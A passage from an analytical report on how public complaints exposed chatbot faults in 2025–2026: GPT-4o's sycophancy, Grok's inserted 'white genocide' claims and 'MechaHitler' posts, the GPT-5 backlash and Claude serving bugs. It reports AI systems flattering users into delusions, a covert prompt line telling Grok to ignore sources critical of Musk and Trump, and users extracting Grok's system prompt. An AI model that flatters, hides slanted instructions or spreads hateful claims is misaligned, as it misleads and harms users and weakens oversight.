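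Altman's phrase "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" also covered more than one version, so Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, blamed a series of updates. Much of the other coverage understandably focused on the latest update, which was the version in the screenshots and the one OpenAI withdrew.

Some of the complaints that reporters collected were not about the GPT-4o update. Entrepreneur included a post from 27 April by Claire Vo, who found GPT-4.1 "WAY too cheery". Vo may well have been right, but GPT-4.1 was a separate model that OpenAI did not add to ChatGPT until 14 May, so her post was not evidence about the update.

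In March, OpenAI had received a different sort of warning. Altman and other leaders got a flood of emails from people having what they considered incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These people felt that it understood them as nobody ever had and was helping them solve mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to some of his staff and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar" as new behaviour that deserved attention. The article doesn't give the exact date, so the emails may have arrived before the 27 March update and concerned an even older version.

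These emails were private, and the people who sent them were not complaining. People who believe a chatbot has recognised their genius have no reason to report a malfunction publicly. Public complaints could therefore leave out the users whom the flattery affected most. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, similarly wrote that the number of universal theories of intelligence and consciousness that strangers sent him rose at least tenfold when the April update arrived, though he called this purely anecdotal.

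Other users liked the new personality, and Transformer found it concerning that so many did. Jang acknowledged that some people thought the model's outgoing style was creative and inspiring, especially for brainstorming, while others found it cringeworthy. A few months later, users campaigned to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it. The weekend's posts showed that many people hated the April version, but they didn't show what share of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users felt that way.

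The rollback left much of the problem in place. OpenAI returned users to the March version, known internally as GG, and described it as "more balanced". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the versions that Altman had just called too sycophantic. It was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that GG took second place at its release on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between anonymous answers.

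Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, but some users talked to ChatGPT for hours a day over weeks or months, so HH can't explain most of what happened to them. The cases don't prove that GG caused the crises either, because a newspaper's collection of cases can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway, or how often such crises happen among all users.

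Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, argued that people were discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at it. He expected later systems to flatter more skilfully and so be harder to catch. GG offers some support for this, because OpenAI restored it as the solution even though its milder flattery had annoyed people too.

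### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised several changes in its two statements, the most direct being to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such tests had already begun and that the affair made it urgent. They also report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Useful new tests could explain this improvement, but so could changes to the model's training.

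Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block launches over bad behaviour, because they rarely hear about launches that a company decides against. The promise covered made-up facts, yet OpenAI released the GPT-6 Luna update in October 2026 despite its extra factual errors. The release shows that the commitment leaves a lot of room for judgement, since OpenAI had promised to consider such faults formally, not to stop a release over every decline.

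OpenAI suggested that it would sometimes let volunteers try a new model in an "alpha" phase before launch. No such phase appears in its release notes up to May 2026, though it may have held private trials. The limited release of ChatGPT's merged modes in November 2026 served a similar purpose, but OpenAI chose the users itself.

The promise to announce even subtle updates has a better public record. In early 2026 the release notes covered a new system prompt for the default personality, a more measured tone, and fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". OpenAI had also promised to explain known limitations, but the notes on these changes list only improvements. OpenAI also disclosed some changes late. On 10 January 2026 it reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in two settings and accidentally reduced it in a third. It explained this in a release note dated 4 February, the day it corrected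 the mistake.

OpenAI had promised users a choice of personalities, and by November 2025 they could select styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Later they could also adjust warmth and emoji use separately. These settings let people who dislike flattery avoid some of it. They do less to protect people who enjoy flattery and may be harmed by it, since those people can choose the warmer setting.

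Least is known about the promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training. OpenAI has not published how it measures this or how much the measure counts. Mowshowitz pointed out that the postmortem contained no commitment to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. The pressure to bring users back continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

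## Grok's inserted political claims, 2025

Most chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders learn of a fault only if a user shares the conversation. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers in public on X (formerly Twitter), where anyone can tag its account under a post and ask a question. By the spring of 2025, many people were using it to settle arguments.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, television and pets. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that white South Africans, especially farmers, are being murdered in an organised campaign. xAI blamed a change to Grok's system prompt. It had given a similar explanation for a smaller incident in February, and it blamed faulty instructions again in July.

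### Wednesday 14 May

A baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson of the Baltimore Orioles. Grok gave a figure for his season, then immediately began discussing attacks on white farmers and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* When another user posted a video of a kitten playing with water in a sink, Grok lectured that thread about South Africa too, according to the propaganda researcher DiResta (2025) in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*.

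Grok's most obvious fault was bringing up the genocide claim when nobody had asked about it. In many replies, it described the claim as disputed. When people told Grok that it was off topic, it apologised and then returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

xAI says the change happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and no outside source confirms this. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting the behaviour first. The ID number of his post, which Hip-Hop Wired linked to, decodes to 10:29 a.m. Pacific, about seven hours after the change. It was already 6:15 a.m. on the US East Coast when the change went in, and the middle of the day in Europe, so somebody may well have complained before Toler did.

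It is less clear when the replies stopped. A press report archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, says Grok had stopped raising the subject by Wednesday afternoon. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the episode lasted several hours. If the change took effect immediately, the episode probably lasted closer to half a day, though few people may have been asking Grok anything at first. By Wednesday afternoon someone had deleted most of the replies, according to The Daily Beast, and several users then posted screenshots of them.

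xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday 15 May it wrote on X that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. In both ChatGPT cases, OpenAI acknowledged the fault before it had finished repairing it. xAI repaired this one first and acknowledged it a day later. Its statement did not explain how it had learned of the problem, so outsiders can't tell whether a public complaint or an internal alarm reached its engineers first.

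### Answers that strangers could check

People who had never used Grok could see this fault because Grok's remarks appeared under posts they were already reading. They could then open its account and find the same remarks under other people's posts.

Users could also test Grok themselves. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted her photo of a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok began its answer with the claim of white genocide. Chatbots' answers normally vary, but Golbeck noticed that Grok's kept making nearly identical points, and she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, Newsday (2025) reported. CNBC got similar replies using several accounts, according to its report on CNBC Africa. Other people tested Grok in Toler's thread until he wrote that X had "fixed it, everyone stop replying to this thread asking Grok questions", as PinkNews'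 *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025) reported. In 2020, when X was still Twitter, users had tested its image cropper in much the same way.

A public reply from Grok is better evidence than a screenshot because readers can see the question, the rest of the thread and the account that answered. They needn't worry about the forged screenshots that have confused complaints about other products. This advantage disappears when someone deletes the reply, and it never applied to private conversations in Grok's own app.

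### xAI's control of X

xAI owned X by then, so the company that made the chatbot also controlled the site where most people were complaining about it. OpenAI had no such control over the Reddit threads about ChatGPT.

There was a good reason to delete Grok's replies, since leaving a false racial claim under unrelated posts would have spread it further. But someone deleted them before xAI had explained anything, so outsiders lost the best evidence of how many there were and when the first one appeared.

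X also decides how widely posts spread. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* cited a 2023 Platformer report about a Super Bowl post by Musk, which got 9 million views while President Biden's got 29 million. Musk demanded changes to the ranking system, and users then saw a flood of his posts. There is no sign that X used this power against complaints about Grok in May 2025, and the complaints did spread widely. But X could limit a complaint's reach without deleting it, and the person who wrote it might never find out.

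Outside attention makes a complaint harder to suppress. Several news organisations had confirmed the pattern by Thursday, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had mocked xAI on X. Altman, who was in a legal battle with Musk, had an obvious interest in embarrassing him, but the fault he joked about was real.

People on X often ask Grok to check claims, and they also asked it to check claims about itself. Its response to CNBC on Wednesday was that the circumstances suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". The response cited users' posts and news reports, so anyone who took it as confirmation was counting the same complaints twice. By Thursday morning, Grok's response to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas.

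### The cause and the culprit

Outside experts identified the likely cause before xAI confirmed it. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that xAI was probably adding text about white genocide in front of whatever people asked. He reasoned that a more careful change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the system prompt, but thought badly done extra training might instead have made Grok apply a new pattern everywhere. These guesses were much better than users' guesses about ChatGPT's gibberish in 2024. The experts had an easier problem, because the strange answers all concerned one political topic, as they would if someone had added an instruction about it.

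Grok gave at least two accounts of the cause. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reports that it gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it called its "verbatim" instructions, which told it to accept the white genocide narrative as real but also to acknowledge complexity. Such instructions would fit its hedged replies. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports that Grok told the outlet a training update had given the topic too much weight. xAI's statement is consistent with the first account and contradicts the second, but it described the inserted instruction without quoting it, so Tufekci's text remains unconfirmed.

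xAI did not name the person who changed the prompt, give a motive or say what happened to them. Newsday attributes the change to an employee, while Gizmodo remarked that xAI had avoided saying so directly. The day before, Musk had shared a post claiming that each of hundreds of white crosses along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo suspected Musk of changing the prompt in response but admitted that it had no proof, and that staff might have wanted to tilt Grok in his favour. The early hour in California doesn't help to rule him in or out, because Musk was in the Middle East, where it was already afternoon.

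Golbeck thought that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused it to come up much more often than intended. If she is right, a more skilful edit would have changed only Grok's answers about South Africa. Users would have had much less reason to notice, because a slanted answer to a relevant question looks like an ordinary answer. Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler in this way.

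### The February instruction

Users had found a subtler edit three months earlier by getting Grok to show them its system prompt. VentureBeat reported that an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the newly released Grok 3's instructions in late February 2025. They included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, Musk was not involved, and xAI removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). A chatbot asked for its prompt can invent one, so Babuschkin's confirmation made these screenshots far stronger evidence than the text Tufekci got in May.

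Users would probably not have discovered this edit through ordinary use, because they can't easily tell which sources a chatbot has skipped. Babuschkin presented the discovery as proof of xAI's openness. However, The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display the prompt. Babuschkin said this instruction was only meant to stop the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

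Public complaint may have prompted the edit. According to eWeek, Babuschkin wrote that the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". He did not specify which posts. That week, users had shared screenshots of Grok's claims that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty, and xAI had stopped those answers by adding another line to the prompt.

Removing the February line did not permanently restore the old answers. When The Decoder tested Grok in April, it no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, even when the questions were rephrased. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had altered Grok by other means, such as further training. One outlet's tests can't prove intent, but if The Decoder was right, users could not have found the change by reading the prompt.

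### The antisemitic posts of July

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. It also made an antisemitic remark about the surname Steinberg and named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate".

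xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July, a code update had accidentally brought back old instructions. xAI wrote that it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled Grok's replies, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday. xAI therefore took at least three hours to stop the replies after noticing the problem, and perhaps much longer.

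xAI's first statement, on Tuesday evening, had given a different impression. It said the company had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). This wording suggests that somebody told xAI, whereas Friday's suggests that its staff saw the replies themselves. Both could be true if staff were reading complaints on X. The sources give no exact time for the first complaint, so they can't show whether users noticed the fault before xAI did.

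To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three of the restored lines: one saying that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", one instructing it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and one instructing it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Matching the tone of a hateful post meant adding more hate, and Grok's reply then presumably became part of the thread it tried to match next. This would explain why neo-Nazi accounts could goad it into recommending a second Holocaust. It explains less well the cases in which, according to Engadget, Grok brought up the Nazis unprompted.

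Public replies had a disadvantage here because they attracted people who liked the fault and made it worse. Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, wrote that "incredible things are happening", and after the repair some users asked for MechaHitler to return. Anyone who counted all posts about Grok that Tuesday as complaints would have included many that approved of the fault.

### What became of xAI's promises

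In May, xAI had promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It had also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The published prompts included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which Newsday found on 15 May. The same day, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews and called that figure "mainstream". The Decoder suggested that this response might be a side effect of the unauthorised change, but the published instruction alone might have caused it.

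In July, reporters could read the line about politically incorrect claims that xAI had added over the weekend, and could see that xAI removed it on Tuesday. But xAI later blamed different lines, including one about offending people. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the GitHub page by hand, so the page didn't reliably match what Grok was running. The timing supports xAI's explanation, because the trouble peaked after Monday night's code update, but xAI's removal of the weekend line suggests that its staff suspected that line too.

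Even a complete archive of prompts would not reveal changes to the model's training. DiResta warned in May that publishing the prompts might become "transparency theater" and end quickly if it embarrassed Musk. The Decoder reported that when someone asked xAI to be more open about its other means of control, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

xAI's promise of a review also had a poor history. Reviewers had missed the February change, according to eWeek. The person who edited the prompt in May had got round an existing review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. Stricter checks might have stopped both. The July instructions arrived through a code update, so a rule about editing prompts may not have covered them. No review would stop a political instruction that the company's leadership wanted.

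There is little sign that the monitoring team helped in July. People watching Grok's answers through the night should have caught any antisemitic replies posted before morning. xAI's explanation did not mention the team, so it may not have existed yet. In May, software that looked for sudden increases in unusual phrases would probably have caught "Kill the Boer" appearing under posts about kittens and baseball.

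The publication promise worked better with Grok 4, which xAI released that same week. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) credited Willison with the discovery. xAI wrote that "we spotted" the problem, changed the prompt to require independent analysis and published the new wording, as Willison recorded. xAI disclosed another fault at the same time. When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier MechaHitler fault and gave that as its name.

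xAI's monitoring has faced other tests since. In August 2026, users reported nonsensical answers from Grok while xAI said its services remained operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). ChatGPT had likewise stayed up while it wrote gibberish in 2024.

Sexualised images that Grok made from photographs of real people are a more serious test. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and related companies, including Grok's developer, on 23 November 2026. The Russian-language report *Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков* (2026) says the states cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group estimates that people used Grok to create and post about 3 million such images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that may have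 depicted children. It says almost 30% of the images of children it identified were still available in posts on X a week later, whereas most of Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025 were deleted within a day. The companies say they have since strengthened their safeguards and block requests that break the rules.

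## The outcry when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT had got worse. Some had probably encountered a real fault, because the software that chose a model for each question broke for part of that day. Many others were angry about the loss of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed deliberately.

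Developers can learn from complaints that a product isn't working as intended. OpenAI already knew it had removed GPT-4o, but it could still learn from the complaints how much people minded and what they had used the model for.

### One day to a reversal

Most users got no notice period. Once an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from its menu and old conversations opened in the nearest version of GPT-5, according to release notes quoted in Willison's (2025) *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. VentureBeat reported that Enterprise and Edu customers could keep the old models for 60 days. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

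Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints filling Reddit's ChatGPT forum almost at once. Some people had lost a way of working built around one model, and others had lost something closer to a companion. A post with 10,000 upvotes called the launch a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped its author through anxiety and depression.

During a Reddit Q&A with OpenAI staff on Friday, at about 11:54 a.m. Pacific time, Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to restore it for Plus subscribers. Willison copied the promise into his blog six minutes later, though Platformer dates it to Sunday. By Tuesday 12 August, Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, and GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, but free users did not get it back.

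### A fault inside an intended change

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models under one name. Software that Altman called the autoswitcher chose which one answered each question, so that hard questions could go to a slower reasoning model. In a Friday post on X, which Willison reproduced, Altman wrote that the autoswitcher had been down for "a chunk of the day" on Thursday and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He didn't give the hours or say which models had answered the questions during that time, but presumably many hard ones went to a quick model.

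Altman also promised to adjust the "decision boundary", the point at which the autoswitcher moves a question from one model to another. OpenAI hasn't published how this works, but suppose the autoswitcher scores each question's difficulty from 0 to 1 and sends everything above 0.7 to the reasoning model. A question that scores 0.6 gets a quick and possibly careless answer, even though nothing is broken. If OpenAI lowers the boundary to 0.5, the same question gets a careful answer. A user who receives the careless answer can't tell whether the autoswitcher has failed, the boundary is too high, or GPT-5 is a weaker model.

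At least four things could therefore have prompted a post saying that ChatGPT had got worse:

| What happened | Did OpenAI intend it? | What a user might notice | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed GPT-4o | Yes | A colder or unfamiliar style, with no way back | Restored it for paying users by 12 August |
| The autoswitcher broke on 7 August | No | Poor answers to hard questions | Said on 8 August that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day |
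| The boundary sent some questions to the wrong model | Only in part: OpenAI set the boundary but then changed it | Uneven answers | Promised adjustments on 8 August |
| ChatGPT returned errors on 7 and 8 August | No | Failed requests or "model not found" messages | Repaired the service |

OpenAI's status page lists only the errors. IsDown's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025) preserves an entry for a problem that lasted about six hours on launch day. OpenAI's *Users encountering rate limit or model not found errors in GPT 5* (2025) covers a little over four hours on the Friday. Neither entry mentions routing. The launch-day entry could conceivably describe part of the same incident. But misrouted questions still got answers, and those answers, like ChatGPT's gibberish in 2024, may not have registered as errors.

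OpenAI may have caught the routing fault itself, and may have known about it on Thursday, while users were still guessing. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reports that Altman wrote on Reddit that "we had a sev". Engineers use "sev" for a problem graded by severity, so someone at the company had apparently logged the fault as an incident. Altman didn't say whether an alarm or a complaint had led them to it.

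Platformer reports that some users suspected the invisible switch was sending everyone's questions to cheaper, less capable models. Altman's account was that something like this did happen for part of Thursday, but by accident. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the motive. In *GPT 4o deprecated on ChatGPT App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber complained that the only way to find out which model had answered was to hover over a tiny icon in the desktop version. OpenAI responded to this complaint too, promising to make it clearer which model was answering.

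The removal also made the fault harder to prove, because most ChatGPT users could no longer compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Many posts complained about both the fault and the removal. One English commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an early comparison of Japanese and English reactions, wrote that the new model "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself" and asked for the old one back as an option. The broken autoswitcher might have caused these problems, or the commenter might have disliked GPT-5 even when it was working properly.

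### What the posts can show

The level of complaints after the repair can help separate the two grievances. If the routing fault had caused most of the anger, complaints should have faded within days.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model labelled posts that mentioned a single AI model as positive, neutral or negative, and the study compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5's release, the positive share fell by 3.5 percentage points and the negative share rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study. Anger about removed features and the belief that performance had declined both rose. Sentiment partly recovered after GPT-5.1, more because anger fell than because enthusiasm grew.

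A fault lasting part of one day can't easily explain a shift over a longer period. But the comparison is too coarse to show how many of Thursday's posts came from the fault, and the researchers warn that it can smooth out short-lived reactions. Their study also shows that a surge of negative posts doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse. The largest rise, 16 points, followed the release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, when many new users encountered errors and downtime.

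*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied people who wanted GPT-4o back, using 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten kinds of dependence it expressed. About 27% of the posts described the model as a companion or an emotional support, about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. One person who had named their chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow".

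Lai then used a program that searched the posts for set phrases to test whether people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to talk about their rights. Language about rights appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice and 14.9% of the rest. There was no clear difference between the two groups in expressions of grief. Lai concludes that the forced removal turned private grievances into a collective protest.

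The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The share of posts with rights language jumped to 51.6% among those that used words such as "forced", but only 31 posts used such words, so the jump rests on 16 posts. Lai kept the two lists of phrases separate, but both concern choice, so some of the link may come from how the study defined them. Lai also cautions that the figures show associations, not causes.

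The sample is even more limited as a guide to what ChatGPT's users thought. Its 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Lai didn't filter out automated accounts, and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Still, 39% of the replies in the sample were addressed to Altman, who was the right person to complain to.

### The warmth people missed

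When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, people grieved for the older model's warmth. Less than four months earlier, users had mocked GPT-4o for flattering them, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update for that reason. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour, describes both episodes and notes that users in August complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their earlier rapport.

The April and August complaints are more consistent than they seem. Few people in August wanted the version that OpenAI had rolled back in April. Most wanted the milder one they had been using since. The people complaining in August may also not have been the ones who complained in April. None of these studies followed the same users from April to August, so nobody knows how many changed their minds.

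OpenAI had reasons to want a less warm model. Shortly before the launch, it had written that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The replacement could therefore look like a safety improvement to OpenAI and a loss to users who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support. Altman said the company was making GPT-5 warmer, and he hoped the result would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o" (TechBriefly, 2025). In November 2025 the owner of the X account roon, whom a later list of signatories identifies as a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

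### From rerouting to retirement

Paying users who got GPT-4o back soon found that they weren't always talking to it. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to what he called "strong reactions to 4o responses" by explaining that the company had started testing such a system. According to the statement quoted by Willison, the system could switch models for a single message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

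Users who complained that GPT-4o no longer sounded like itself were right in at least some cases, because they had chosen one model and were getting answers from another. OpenAI had made the switch deliberately as a safety measure, and it worked much as designed. The company had announced it several weeks earlier, but the announcement was easy to miss.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which it did. Fifteen days was short notice for users who had been promised "plenty of notice". After the first removal, Platformer had argued that people deserved at least several months. OpenAI said that it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that nearly all use had moved to GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

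The campaign was busiest around the retirement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original #keep4o posts, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made a definite demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. About a fifth objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the rerouting. These shares are provisional because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only the coding of people's reasons, on a sample of 200.

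### A real loss or a small group?

Much of the evidence that OpenAI had overlooked something came from its own staff. Turley said that not keeping GPT-4o available, at least for a while, "was a miss", and that the "level of attachment" had surprised him. Altman wrote that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". He also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

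OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 mainly on its programming scores and lower rate of made-up facts. A Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". Those scores would not have shown whether GPT-5 was worse at these, but users could tell OpenAI. Willison, who tests models constantly, said he wouldn't know how to test emotional nuance.

The main evidence that the complaints came from a small, attached group is the 0.1% figure. OpenAI described the people who had asked for GPT-4o back as "a subset of Plus and Pro users", and Turley was struck by how polarised the Reddit comments were, according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*. If OpenAI had assumed the hashtag represented all its users, it would have kept an old model running for very few of them.

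But 0.1% is a poor measure of how many people minded in August. Only paying subscribers could use the model menu (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026), so if OpenAI counted all users, the share among those who could choose GPT-4o must have been higher. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. By January, some of the most upset people may have left, and others had newer models that OpenAI had changed in response to their complaints.

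A small percentage of ChatGPT's users can also be a lot of people. The service had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000, more than a hundred times the number of accounts in Wu's collection. OpenAI didn't say what total its percentage referred to, so the true number may be well below 700,000.

GPT-4o's popularity before August doesn't show how many people preferred it either. It had been the default for 451 days, and many people probably used it because they never opened the menu. OpenAI learned more when it restored the model and watched who deliberately selected it, as Altman had said it would. It could have run that trial before removing GPT-4o from everyone's menu. Free users couldn't select the restored model, so the 0.1% figure doesn't show how many of them would have gone back.

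## Claude's intermittent faults, August and September 2025

In August 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had got worse, especially in programming. Anthropic found three bugs in its serving system. The oldest dated from 5 August, and the company publicly admitted it five weeks later. Users complained early, but engineers took weeks to find the causes, partly because the bugs affected some users repeatedly and others not at all.

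### Five weeks to an admission

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | About 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, the mid-sized Claude model, start going to the wrong servers |
| Early August | Some users report worse answers |
| 25 and 26 August | Anthropic deploys two changes, each of which introduces another bug |
| 28 August | Opus 4.1, the most powerful Claude model, recovers after a rollback |
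| 29 August | A load-balancing change misroutes more requests, complaints spike, and Anthropic admits the Opus fault |
| 31 August | Misrouting reaches 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| 2 to 4 September | Anthropic deploys fixes for all three bugs |
| 9 September | Anthropic admits the Sonnet 4 faults |
| 12 September | Anthropic makes a further rollback, on Opus 3, and says it has found the causes |
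| 17 September | Anthropic publishes its postmortem |

IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves the notice of 29 August, which attributed worse answers from Opus 4.1 between 17:30 UTC on 25 August and 02:00 UTC on 28 August to new serving software. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison calculated that the problem lasted 56.5 hours. He found the admission notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

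The models and dates in that notice match one of the bugs in the postmortem, so the two documents probably describe the same fault. If they do, Anthropic removed the fault from Opus 4.1 within three days but left it in Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and has not explained the gap.

Anthropic did not admit the problems with Sonnet 4 until 00:15 UTC on 9 September, after it had deployed its fixes. A paying customer complained in I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* that the company had stayed silent while its forums filled with cancellations. He thought it spoke up only because OpenAI's Sam Altman had shared a screenshot of one of those forums. A Hacker News user linked to an Altman post, presumably the same one, with an ID that decodes to 17:48 UTC on 8 September, about six and a half hours before the admission. Altman may have hastened the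 announcement, but he can't have prompted the repairs, which began on 2 September.

The notice of 9 September described the misrouting as resolved. According to Anthropic's postmortem, engineers deployed the fix on 4 September but did not finish rolling it out to the company's platform until 16 September and to Amazon's until 18 September. Some users who said in mid-September that Claude was still unreliable may therefore have been right.

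### The three bugs

Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary short requests to servers it was preparing for a version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). These requests got worse answers, but Anthropic didn't say why. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that the servers ran a slightly differently trained model. A commenter in a Hacker News thread on Anthropic's postmortem suspected a memory-saving technique that suits long texts better than short ones.

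**Stray characters.** On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai characters. The fault could also cause obvious syntax errors in code, which were harder to recognise as a new problem because Claude sometimes made such errors anyway.

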